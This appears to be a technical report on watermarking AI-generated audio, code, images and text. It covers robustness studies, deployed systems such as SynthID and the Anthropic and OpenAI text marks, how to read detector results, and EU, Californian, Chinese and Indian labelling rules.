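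WavMark, a watermark for speech, stores up to 32 bits in each second of audio sampled 16,000 times per second, or at most one bit per 500 samples. This is similar to a 256-bit mark in a 256 by 256 colour image, which has 768 colour values per bit.

Ordinary compression does little harm to audio watermarks. In the 2026 benchmark, Meta's AudioSeal kept 99.7% of its bits after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, and WavMark kept all of them. The mark's frequency matters more than the number of samples. When the sound was reduced to 8,000 samples per second, roughly telephone quality, AudioSeal's base version kept 99.9% of its bits, while its streaming version did no better than guessing. Sound at that sampling rate contains nothing above 4 kHz. The base version puts its mark mostly below 2 kHz, but the streaming version mainly uses the band from 4 to 6 kHz.

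O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, tested five marks on 200 five-second speech clips. The table shows the percentage of marked clips found for four of them, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre | MaskMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Faint noise (20 dB below the speech) | 100 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
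| Reverberation | 96 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| Change of speed | 15 | 0 | 27 | 100 |
| Change of pitch | 4 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| EnCodec (neural codec) | 100 | 0 | 68 | 15 |
| FACodec (neural codec) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The first five rows mostly fit the prediction. MaskMark's results show that an audio mark can survive changes of speed and pitch, although these changes defeat most current marks. *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (2025) covers nine schemes, including AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre. All nine read less than 60% of their bits correctly after a pitch change that left the sound quality high.

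The same study also tested marked clips that had been played through a laptop's speaker and recorded again with a microphone, a test with no close counterpart in the image experiments. At half a metre, most of the nine schemes performed little better than chance, though WavMark and Timbre still did well. None was reliable at five metres. The test was small, with only five clips per scheme, but re-recording clearly made the marks harder to read. It adds background noise and echoes and removes some frequencies, which also happens by accident when someone films a phone playing a clip.

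### Neural codecs

The prediction fails in the last two rows of O'Reilly and colleagues' table. A neural codec uses one network to reduce sound to a short series of codes and another to synthesise a new sound wave from them. The words and the voice stay nearly the same, but the new wave doesn't have to reproduce the tiny deviations that carried the mark. This is the audio version of regeneration, and it can happen without anyone intending an attack, since engineers also build these codecs to send speech over slow connections.

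Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, reports that AudioSeal's detector, at a false positive rate of 1%, found every mark after MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second. After compression by four neural codecs that run at 1 to 4 kilobits per second, it found only 0.9% to 2.2% of the marks, which is about the rate at which it flags unmarked clips by mistake.

An audio codec with a low data rate can still leave room for a watermark. The codec Mimi keeps only 1,100 bits per second, but ten seconds at that rate contain 11,000 bits, and a mark that only indicates its presence needs very few of them. When Juvela trained a mark with Mimi in the loop, the detector found 96.7% of the marks that had passed through Mimi. The same mark survived SNAC, another codec with a similar data rate, in only 2.3% of clips. Training with both codecs gave detection rates of 80% to 84%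 on those two and 63% to 77% on two low-rate codecs not used in training. After three randomly chosen codecs in a row, the rate was 22%.

In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) measured why placement matters so much. They put the mark in the internal values of the EnCodec codec instead of the sound wave, then decoded the sound and encoded it again at 6 kilobits per second. On average, 37.5% of the mark came back in its original direction, compared with 15.8% of a random change of the same size. This fraction corresponds to $\rho$, the share of a mark that remains in each value after an edit.

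After four passes through EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second, their detector found 89% of the marks and AudioSeal's found 11%, though theirs also had more false positives (2.8% against almost none). Sound quality was also lower, mostly because of the codec itself. With another codec, TiCodec, only 7% of their marks survived.

Replacing the speaker's voice is a more drastic change. In the nine-scheme study, the researchers tested seven of the marks against AI voice conversion, and the detectors then read about half the bits correctly, no better than guessing.

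A ten-second speech clip has 160,000 samples, hundreds of times the number of tokens in a page of prose. Yet AudioSeal's detector finds only 1% to 2% of marks after several codecs that leave every word in place. At the same false positive rate, Huo and colleagues' detector for SynthID-Text found 24% to 44% after a plain paraphrase. These figures show that having many values gives no protection when an edit replaces them all, but they can't be used to rank the two media, because a codec and a paraphraser do different things.

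### Computer code

A model that writes code has few choices, because the syntax and the task fix most tokens, so a mark made during generation should be weaker than in prose. Once the program is finished, its variable names, comments and line breaks can be changed without affecting how it runs. A mark in the names or layout therefore has more room, but any programmer can change these too.

The first part of the prediction holds. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on prose and code with two open models. Their detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code it scored 0.55 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Between 25% and 31% of the programs came out identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those versions apart.

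If the scores of marked and unmarked programs follow bell curves of equal width, 0.55 to 0.57 corresponds to a typical z-score of about 0.2. By the square law, a z-score of 4.5 would require more than 300 times as much code. The watermark also made little difference to how well the programs worked, as it lowered correctness by three percentage points with one model and had no measurable effect with the other.

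The second part of the explanation also holds for code. When Fernandez and colleagues had a model rewrite finished programs to add a mark, much of the mark ended up in the variable names. In one example, a function that checks for prime numbers kept its logic, but "verdict" became "result" and "number" became "n". They warn that detection rates for code can mislead, because programs that fail their tests often end in repeated text, which raises the detection score.

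Renaming can remove this kind of mark. *SWaRL* (2026) replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the names in short Python programs. Detection fell steadily as the share rose, both for the original green list and for SWEET, a version that marks only the less predictable tokens. One reason, according to *MATRIX* (2026), is that a name that took up two tokens may take up five after renaming, which misaligns the groups of tokens that the detector scores. Automatic formatting tools, which many programmers run routinely, can also erase a mark in spaces and line breaks.

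Some newer schemes put the mark in the structure of the program instead. MATRIX's mark doesn't depend on formatting, so reformatting leaves it intact. SWaRL's trained detector kept working at every level of renaming. A mark is less likely to survive when a language model rewrites the program. In the experiments for *RoCoMark* (2026), five language models rewrote marked programs, and detection varied with the model used, even among programs that still worked. *Disappearing Ink* reports near-chance detection for SynthID-Text and similar marks after automatic tools rewrite code without changing its function.

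### How the media rank

The table compares the predictions with the results. The last column covers marks in pixel values, sound waves or word choices, at a false positive rate of 1%. Its image figures come from the text-guided edits that Wu, Li and colleagues tested.

| Medium | Values or tokens | Predicted rank | Observed rank, everyday edits | Marks found after an AI model remakes the content |
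|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, 10 seconds | 1.9 billion | 1 | 1–2 | no comparable figure |
| Image, 512 by 512 | 786,432 | 2 | 1–2 | 16–75% |
| Speech, 10 seconds | 160,000 | 3 | 3 | 1–2% after four neural codecs |
| Prose, one page | about 400 | 4 | 4 | 24–44% |
| Code, one page | about 400 | 5 | 5 | near chance even when unedited |

The observed ranks are a judgement, because no study has put all five media through equivalent edits. The 2026 benchmark comes closest. After a wide range of edits, its detectors recovered or confirmed the mark in 92% of videos, 62% of images and 24% of audio clips. But the audio test included changes of pitch and speed and required all 16 bits to be correct, while a video passed with about 65% of its 256 bits correct. The video figure therefore overstates video's lead over images, and the compression tests show no such lead.

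The number of values explains the least. It correctly ranks the media by how well their marks survive everyday edits, but video marks are not clearly more robust than picture marks, even though video has 2,400 times as many values. A neural codec still removes the mark from a speech clip of 160,000 samples. Entropy explains why the same scheme works less well on code than on prose with a similar number of tokens.

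The kind of edit best explains whether a mark survives. With the mark unchanged, switching from MP3 to the Mimi codec lowers AudioSeal's detection rate from 100% to 1.3%, a larger drop than any between neighbouring media in the ranking. As with regenerated images, having more values cannot compensate for an edit that removes the mark completely. Juvela's mark survived Mimi without longer clips because training had moved it into features of the sound that the codec preserves.

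## Watermarks in use: SynthID and other deployed systems

Google has used SynthID in its products since 29 August 2023, at first only for images. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced a test version for a limited number of business customers using Imagen, Google's image generator. The detection tool gave its result as one of three confidence levels. Google DeepMind expected the watermark to withstand filters, colour changes and JPEG compression, but warned that it "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations".

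Google next extended SynthID to audio, including the output of its music model Lyria, and in May 2024 to text and video. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google marks each frame of a video and marks the soundtrack separately. Its checker can therefore report a mark in the sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds of a clip and none in the pictures.

Gowal and colleagues reported in October 2025 that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A year later, the company's total was 180 billion images and videos, plus 240,000 years of audio, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. These two totals don't give a growth rate because the first counts video frames and the second counts videos. Google's May 2026 report of over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio is a better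 baseline. If Google counted the same way in May as in the later total, it marked roughly half a billion images and videos a day in between, and the amount of marked audio quadrupled. None of these totals includes text.

People now use the checks in Google Search, the Gemini app and the Chrome browser more than a million times a day. Rijo explains that the system can return no verdict when a score is inconclusive. This lets Google limit both false positives and misses, but it leaves some files undecided.

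### Why companies share an image mark but not a text mark

Google adds its watermark after a picture is generated, so one detector can serve all its generators, and the company can retrain the detector without changing any of them. The encoder is harder to change because the detector has to keep recognising pictures already in circulation.

SynthID-Text marks text during sampling, since marking a finished text would mean rewording it. Each company therefore has to build text marking into the software that runs its models, and the mark depends on how that software is set up. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that exclude unlikely tokens. An encoder that marks finished pictures does not depend on the generator's settings.

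Post-hoc marking also makes it easy for one company to use another's system. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026, and Google's detector also recognises content from the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google says support for Apple is coming "soon". Google named the speech company ElevenLabs as an adopter in May, but ElevenLabs isn't on Constantin's list of partners whose content the detector recognises, so using SynthID may not be enough to make a company's content checkable with Google's detector.

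Text marks are more fragmented. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, but with its own key, so a detector that has only Google's key can't identify Claude's text. A joint service could try several keys. With ten keys, it would need only about a quarter more text than with one to keep false positives at one in 100,000, so the main obstacle to a shared text detector is probably that competing companies would have to trust someone with their keys.

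### The public detector

On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, having offered an early version to journalists, media professionals and researchers since May 2025. Kohli (2026), *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, describes the site as a standalone platform for identifying content made with Google's own AI or its partners' tools. The free site accepts images, video and audio.

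The new site checks for marks from all the partners at once, Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Previously, someone with a picture of unknown origin had to try both the Gemini app, which recognises only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's verification page, which recognises only marks from OpenAI's. Users of the new site have to sign in, and Google told Simons that they can do so only with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account.

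Google's detector site doesn't accept text. But when the detector still had a waiting list, the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, wrote that Google claimed the detector could identify text as well as images, video and audio.

Developers have also struggled to learn whether Google watermarks text returned through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small game asked because European law requires such marks. The first person to answer said that API text carried no mark and that Google had no plans to add one, but later checked "with the team" and posted a correction saying that Google does mark API text.

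That didn't end the confusion, and other developers asked for written confirmation for particular models. The latest reply was less direct, stating that Google applies SynthID to several kinds of content and doesn't publish a starting date for each model. It did state clearly that no public tool can check text from the Gemini API. Google's open-source detector works only for people who run a model themselves and manage their own keys. Google is developing text support for a detection service for its cloud customers but has given no release date.

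Outsiders without the key can test whether a service watermarks its text. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, describes a test that sends a model many similar prompts and looks for the regularities a watermark leaves in the model's word choices. The test clearly detected SynthID-Text in a model that the lab ran on its own computers. It found no reliable evidence of a watermark in the Gemini 1.5 API, which matched Google's statement at the time that only the Gemini app and website watermarked text. That result is too old to settle the question for current models, but a developer could repeat the test. The test can't show whether a particular passage came from Gemini.

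### The live trial of SynthID-Text

Google's trial of its text watermark in Gemini covered close to 20 million responses, according to Rijo. The researchers used the distortion-free version of the scheme and found no significant change in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Such a large trial can reveal quite small effects. Suppose half the responses were marked and users gave a thumbs-up to 1% of all responses. Chance alone would rarely make the two groups' thumbs-up rates differ by more than 0.01 percentage points, so a drop from 1% to 0.98% would stand out. But ratings are a crude measure. Each user sees one answer at a time, so ratings couldn't reveal, for example, that a fixed key made answers to the same question less varied.

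The trial did not test robustness. Users rated Gemini's answers before anyone could edit or translate them. Their ratings didn't depend on whether a detector could find the mark, so a mark too weak to detect would have passed just as easily.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done about text

OpenAI held back a text watermark for years. The newsletter God of Prompt cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the company worried about false positives and losing users to competitors. Both companies now give the EU's AI Act as their reason for marking text.

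Anthropic announced its text mark on 14 August 2026. It applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. By December the company listed text marks for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and for older ones back to Claude Opus 3. The mark covers text that developers get through the API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It contains nothing that identifies a user or a conversation.

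In August Anthropic promised a detection API "soon". Detection is now in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some companies that have to check their own Claude output can use it too.

Anthropic relies on metadata for images. When Claude produces a file such as a PNG or JPEG, it attaches a signed C2PA record that anyone can check with a free tool. Claude's pictures therefore have no mark in the content itself, unlike its text, even though a picture has more room for one.

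On 5 October 2026, OpenAI said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for certain models, but it is off by default. Rijo reports that OpenAI decided against a worldwide default at launch and said the regional approach leaves room to learn from real use.

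Anyone can use OpenAI's web page for checking images and audio, but only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use its text detector, because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

The company's own test results help explain this caution. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports detection rates for 400-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector finds 92% of unedited passages, 66% after synonyms replace 10% of the words, and 17% after they replace 25%. An editor tidying a draft could easily change 10% of the words. By the usual bell-curve estimate, about 73% of the signal remains after the 10% replacement and about 37% after the 25% replacement.

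Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's paper on the mark, told 樊 that a detected watermark is a reason to check further and can't show how much of a text a person wrote. Li also said that settings tuned on English don't carry over directly to Chinese, because vocabulary and writing habits differ. The method can work in any language, but detection rates measured in English may not apply to others.

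Mistral, a French AI company, published its own text watermark on 2 December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* uses keyed sampling with several hidden sets of keys, so that answers can still vary. The company reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is a stricter threshold than OpenAI's, but the two results are hard to compare because the models and texts differ.

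The table summarises what the three largest providers do:

| Company | Mark in images | Mark in text | Who can check the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID-Text; API coverage confirmed only in a forum reply | No public tool |
| OpenAI | SynthID, plus C2PA metadata | textGrain, by default only in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Anthropic | None; C2PA metadata only | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |

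### Independent checks

Anyone can test a public image detector with pictures whose origin they know. The security researcher Neal Krawetz tested three systems this way, according to the news site NeuronFeed. He found that SynthID's detection rate was close to 95%, compared with a claimed 99.97%, and that Adobe's TrustMark wrongly flagged 10% to 20% of unmarked pictures. He also concluded that Stable Signature, a 48-bit mark from Meta with public code, was less accurate than claimed.

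NeuronFeed gives no sample sizes and doesn't describe the edits, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the SynthID result. If the true rate were 99.97%, a test of 100 marked pictures would produce at least one miss only about 3% of the time, and five misses would be practically impossible. The edits may have been harsher than those in Google's laboratory tests, some pictures may have been flat ones that Google deliberately left unmarked, or the deployed system may be less reliable than the one Google tested.

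TrustMark's false positives are more worrying. If 100 out of 1,000 pictures carried the mark, the detector would raise 90 to 180 false alarms among the other 900, about as many as the real detections or more. NeuronFeed contrasts the TrustMark result with a claimed bit accuracy of 96%, but the two don't conflict, because bit accuracy measures how well the decoder reads marked pictures.

According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed fakes made with Meta's own image generator after someone had cropped them. Laboratory tests had already shown that cropping defeats some marks. Even an image mark deployed by a large company, then, may not survive everyday edits.

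Similar checks of text are difficult because none of the three large providers lets the public use its text detector. Most published figures come from the companies themselves or from researchers who ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text with their own keys.

### How to read a detector's answer

How much a user can learn from a detector's answer depends on the detector's error rates and on how likely a mark was beforehand. The table starts from a 50% chance that a picture or passage came from a system that marks its output, and shows how each answer changes that estimate. The SynthID-O figure comes from Google's laboratory test with everyday edits. Since NeuronFeed gives no false positive rate for SynthID, the second row assumes 0.1%.

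| Content | Marks found | False positive rate | Estimate after "detected" | Estimate after "not detected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, Google's test of SynthID-O | 99.98% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.02% |
| Image, Krawetz's rate for SynthID | 95% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 5% |
| OpenAI text, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% | 1% | 99% | 7% |
| The same with 10% of words replaced | 66% | 1% | 99% | 26% |
| The same with 25% of words replaced | 17% | 1% | 94% | 46% |

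A positive answer is strong evidence in every row. Editing mostly weakens the negative answer. When synonyms have replaced a quarter of the words, "not detected" barely changes the estimate. Users seldom know how much a text has been edited.

How far to trust a positive result also depends on how likely the item was to be marked before the test. If only one item in 100 came from a system that marks its output, a positive result would raise that probability from 1% to 91% for an image, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but to only 48% for an unedited 400-token passage. A teacher who checks every essay in a class of mostly honest students therefore has much less reason to trust a positive result than a fact-checker who tests one suspicious picture.

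A correct positive result does not show what the AI system did. Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI", so a real photograph can carry the mark after someone has retouched it with an AI tool. In a video, a mark in the soundtrack alone might mean that someone added an AI voice to genuine footage, or that the footage is AI-made and has lost its own mark.

In text, a mark shows even less about authorship. Anthropic points out that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise. A translation by Claude carries a full-strength mark because Claude chose every word, even if all the ideas are a human author's. A text that Claude only proofread may carry almost no mark. The strength of the mark therefore depends on how many of the words the model chose. Someone may also have edited the marked passage since then or added it to a longer document.

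A negative result doesn't rule out AI, whatever the medium. The content may have been made before the company began marking its output, and OpenAI adds that the product or file type may be unsupported, or an audio clip may be too short. If a picture has had only light edits, "not detected" is still fairly good evidence that it wasn't made with the current tools of a company known to use SynthID.

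With text, it is rarely safe to conclude from a missing watermark that AI didn't write it. A ChatGPT answer may lack a watermark because the user was outside the European Union, and an answer from an older Claude model may lack one because a developer changed the temperature. Even when a text is watermarked, it may be too short or too predictable for the detector to find the mark.

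## What laws and provenance standards ask of images and of text

The European Union requires AI companies to mark both images and text, but it accepts weaker marking in text. California requires marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. These differences are some evidence of how strong a mark regulators think each medium can carry, although some have other causes, such as a particular concern about deepfakes.

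### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

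Only the second sentence, which concerns how well the mark works, is limited to what is technically feasible. A company can therefore argue that no available text mark reliably survives a paraphrase, but will find it harder to argue that it needn't mark text at all.

In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that a solution is feasible if companies can implement it with currently available technology. Companies don't have to use experimental methods. But the test is objective, so a small company can't use its limited resources as an excuse. On this reading, companies probably don't yet have to use sentence-level marks, which take far more computation. Ordinary marks in word choices are harder to call infeasible now that several large companies use them.

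### What the code asks of each medium

A voluntary code gives more detail. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board consider it an adequate way to show compliance, and that companies that don't sign it may face closer scrutiny.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires images, audio and video to carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The same applies to text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or a Word document. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need a watermark.

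An image that loses its metadata can still have a watermark, but a chatbot's answer has only a watermark to begin with, and watermarks are weaker in text than in images.

The code's stated reason for the 200-token limit is that current techniques have "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length. OpenAI's detector misses about one in five unedited marked passages of that length. The limit is also the same whatever the text's entropy. The formula for keyed sampling gives a 200-token text an expected z-score of 3.2 at 0.35 nats per token but only 1.6 at 0.18, so the detector will miss a formulaic contract clause far more often than an imaginative story of the same length.

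The Commission's guidelines also exclude some content, including single words, image captions, icon-sized graphics and source code. Source code has very little room for a watermark, but the Commission excludes it because the duty is meant to protect people from deception, and source code is written for computers to run. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence of what regulators think about the technology.

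Grammar correction and AI translation of text are exempt as editing, but summaries and substantial paraphrases need a mark. An AI translation can therefore lawfully have no watermark, which is another reason a missing mark does not prove that a human wrote the text.

The code requires marks to withstand typical changes as far as is technically feasible. For images, these include compression, cropping, rotation, and printing and scanning. For text, they include word substitution, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. The best image marks withstand most of the changes listed for images. But paraphrasing alone makes most SynthID-Text marks undetectable, so text marks can comply only because the code limits the requirement to what is technically feasible.

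The code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, so two signatories could both claim to comply even if one's marks were much weaker than the other's. Each company also chooses which deliberate attacks, including regeneration, are plausible enough to test.

### Who can check the mark

The European Commission says a mark doesn't comply unless there is a way to detect it. Companies must normally provide a free public detector for any content the public may see. The code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text, because their detectors may give misleading or low-confidence results. Companies may limit those detectors to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, until better methods become standard. This exception is an official acknowledgement that text marks work less well than image marks.

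Smaller companies that build products on someone else's model also face difficulties, because they may rely on the model developer's mark but remain responsible for complying with the law. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the developers who wanted written confirmation included the maker of a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain. Google referred developers to its transparency documents and added that forum replies aren't legal advice. Many restaurant messages are probably shorter than 200 tokens, and the code wouldn't require a watermark in messages that short.

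By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. One permitted method is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that identifies which company's detector to use. A signpost of ten bits would be a small addition to an image payload of 100 or 256 bits, but in text it would require a much longer passage than a mark with no payload. A shared service that sends each text to several detectors would avoid the need for a longer passage.

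### California, China and India

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires companies to offer users a visible label for AI-generated images, video and audio, add a hidden disclosure to that content, and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. According to TechInformed, the Act is now in force and these duties don't extend to text. The Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and lawmakers are considering changes to it.

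An earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB942*, would have required a tool that could check text as well as images, video and audio. LexBlog points out that the final Act still mentions text in its definition of a generative AI system, although legislators removed it from the duties. Doubts about text watermarks could explain the change, but so could the bill's origins in concern about deepfakes, which California law defines as audio or visual content.

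*California's AI Transparency Act Explained* (Zafar, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026, the day the European duty took effect. From 2027, websites that host AI systems for others to use may not knowingly offer one that omits the required disclosures.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, cover text. Services subject to the labelling duty have to put a visible notice at the beginning, end or another suitable point in the text. Hidden labels go into a file's metadata, and the measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. India's February 2026 amendment to its rules for online intermediaries defines synthetic content as audio, visual or audio-visual information, which excludes plain text.

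| Jurisdiction | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (code of practice) | Signed metadata and a watermark | A watermark from 200 tokens; signed metadata too if the file can hold it |
| California | A hidden disclosure that is very hard to remove, plus an optional visible label | No duty |
| China | A visible label and metadata; watermark encouraged | A visible notice, plus metadata in files; watermark encouraged |
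| India | A label, plus permanent metadata or a similar record where feasible | Outside the definition |

Only the European rules call for a watermark in the words themselves. The notice China requires is much easier to add than a watermark, but anyone who copies the text can delete it.

### Signed metadata and how a watermark can restore it

C2PA, the metadata standard that OpenAI and Anthropic use for images, attaches a signed record to a file. The software that creates the picture records what made it and when, then calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the protected content changes. It signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate, and an altered picture no longer matches its hash. An unmarked picture has practically no chance of passing the check by accident.

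The record is easy to lose, however. According to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, it can be lost through re-encoding, format conversion, screen capture or uploading to a service that strips fields it doesn't recognise. A screenshot is a new file that contains the visible pixels but not the old metadata.

A watermark can reconnect the picture to its record. The company gives each picture an identifier, embeds it as the watermark's payload and stores the signed record in a database under that identifier. Someone who finds a copy without metadata can use the decoder to read the identifier from the pixels, then look up the record. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2024) propose a watermark for this purpose in *InvisMark*, a paper from Microsoft. The alternative is to search the database for pictures that look nearly the same, but the researchers say such matches often lack precision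 and need a person to check them.

The link works only while the database is available. The link also needs protection against forgery, since an attacker who copies a mark onto another picture could make the decoder retrieve the wrong record. A stored thumbnail would let the user compare the original picture with the one being checked.

If the watermark's payload could hold the whole record, the database would be unnecessary, but a common type of digital signature alone takes 512 bits, twice Pixel Seal's entire payload.

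### How many bits an identifier needs

With 32 bits there are about 4.3 billion possible identifiers, which sounds like plenty. But if a company assigns them at random, two pictures are likely to share one after only about 77,000 pictures. That many pictures form roughly three billion pairs, and each pair has one chance in 4.3 billion of matching. For $n$ items and $b$ bits, the probability of at least one collision is approximately

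$$P = 1 - e^{-n^2/2^{\,b+1}} .$$

The table shows how many items it takes to reach a 50% chance of a collision. The last column is based on an assumed rate of half a billion items a day, roughly the rate at which Google has recently marked images and videos.

| Identifier | Items for a 50% chance | Time at half a billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 77,000 | 13 seconds |
| 48 bits | 20 million | 57 minutes |
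| 64 bits | 5.1 billion | 10 days |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ | 7,300 years |
| 128 bits | $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 120 million years |

A company could avoid collisions by numbering its pictures in order, but at this rate it would run out of 32-bit numbers in less than nine days. Nearly every number would then belong to a picture, so a single misread bit would lead to the wrong record. Separate companies would also have to agree on who uses which numbers.

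A decoder can misread enough bits to corrupt the identifier in a watermark. Xu and colleagues report that after random crops, InvisMark's decoder correctly read 97.3% of the bits in a 100-bit payload on one collection of photographs. If the errors were independent, all 100 bits would be correct only about 6% of the time. The researchers therefore also built a 256-bit version, which has room for a standard 128-bit identifier and another 128 bits for error correction.

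Ordinary text seldom has room for an identifier of this length. At 0.35 nats per token, or about half a bit, 100 bits would use all the entropy in 200 tokens. A practical detector needs far more text than that. With plain keyed sampling and a separate key for each identifier, keeping false positives to one in 100,000 would require these lengths:

| Payload | Unedited text | With 10% of tokens changed |
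|---|---|---|
| None | 360 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| 32 bits | 1,200 tokens | 3,500 tokens |
| 100 bits | 3,000 tokens | 8,700 tokens |

The last column assumes a seed based on the previous four tokens. On that assumption, a 100-bit identifier would take seven or eight pages of unedited text, or more than 20 after light editing. A detector also could not try $2^{100}$ keys one by one, so a working system would need another way to encode the identifier.

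European law doesn't require an identifier, since a zero-bit mark is enough to label a text as AI-made. Under the Commission's guidelines, marking should show how content was made, not who created it, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. An identifier that leads to the AI system's name and the date fits this principle much better than one that leads to a user's account.

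### Searching a log of past outputs

A company can try to recognise its model's text without a watermark by keeping a copy of everything the model writes. To check a passage, it searches these copies for the same words or a similar meaning. A search by meaning may find the original even after a paraphrase has replaced every word choice that carried a watermark. It also works on predictable text.

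False matches are a bigger problem than storage when logging a model's answers. A billion answers of 500 tokens take up about two terabytes as plain text, but each one is another chance for an unrelated text to match. To keep the false positive rate to 0.1% with that many answers, the chance of a match with any given one must be about one in a trillion. Many people also write nearly the same thing about a common question, so a match on a short factual answer is weak evidence that the model wrote it.

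The log is a privacy risk. Even if it leaves out users' questions, answers about an illness, a divorce or a confidential source can reveal what someone asked. A public search of the log could leak information too, since anyone could submit a guess and learn whether the model had written something similar.

The European Commission's code allows logging as an optional supplement but doesn't accept it, or the similar method of fingerprinting, as sufficient on its own. Companies that log may record only outputs, must limit how long they keep them and must give users control over what is logged. These safeguards make detection less complete, because a text can outlast its log entry by years and someone who plans to pass off AI writing as their own can choose not to have it logged.

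### Signed documents

A company can attach a signed record to a PDF or Word file much as it does to a picture. The method doesn't depend on the text's entropy or length, so it works for a one-line certificate as well as for a book. A valid signature also gives an essentially certain answer, unlike a statistical text mark.

A provenance record stored in a file is lost when someone copies only the words into an email or a web form. An AI company could put a signature below the text as a visible line of about 86 characters, but readers could easily delete it. Correcting even a comma also invalidates a signature that covers the exact text.

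A publisher could instead sign text that people wrote. The signature would show who vouches for the text and that nobody has changed it since, but a person can just as easily sign a chatbot's answer. A signature can also expose an author who needs to stay anonymous. Under the code, companies are to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the record that labels content as AI-made.

### Hidden characters

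Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible width and several kinds of space that look almost alike. Two invisible characters can stand for 0 and 1, so 128 of them can carry a 128-bit identifier inside a short sentence. This leaves the wording intact, which makes the method attractive for contracts and poems. It also avoids the limit set by entropy because it adds characters instead of influencing word choice.

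Hellmeier (2025), in *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, tested ten such methods on six language models. He hid the words "Secret Message" in a dummy text and first asked each model whether the text contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for all ten marked versions and for the unmarked original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one mark, and the much smaller Teuken 7B noticed only one. The test included only one unmarked text, so it provides little evidence of how often the models would raise false alarms.

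Hellmeier then told the models which method he had used and asked for the message. None returned the exact words, though Gemini came close once with "this is a secret message". When he also supplied the program code for each method, GPT-5 recovered the full message in five of the ten cases. Gemini did so in four, or five if capitalization is ignored.

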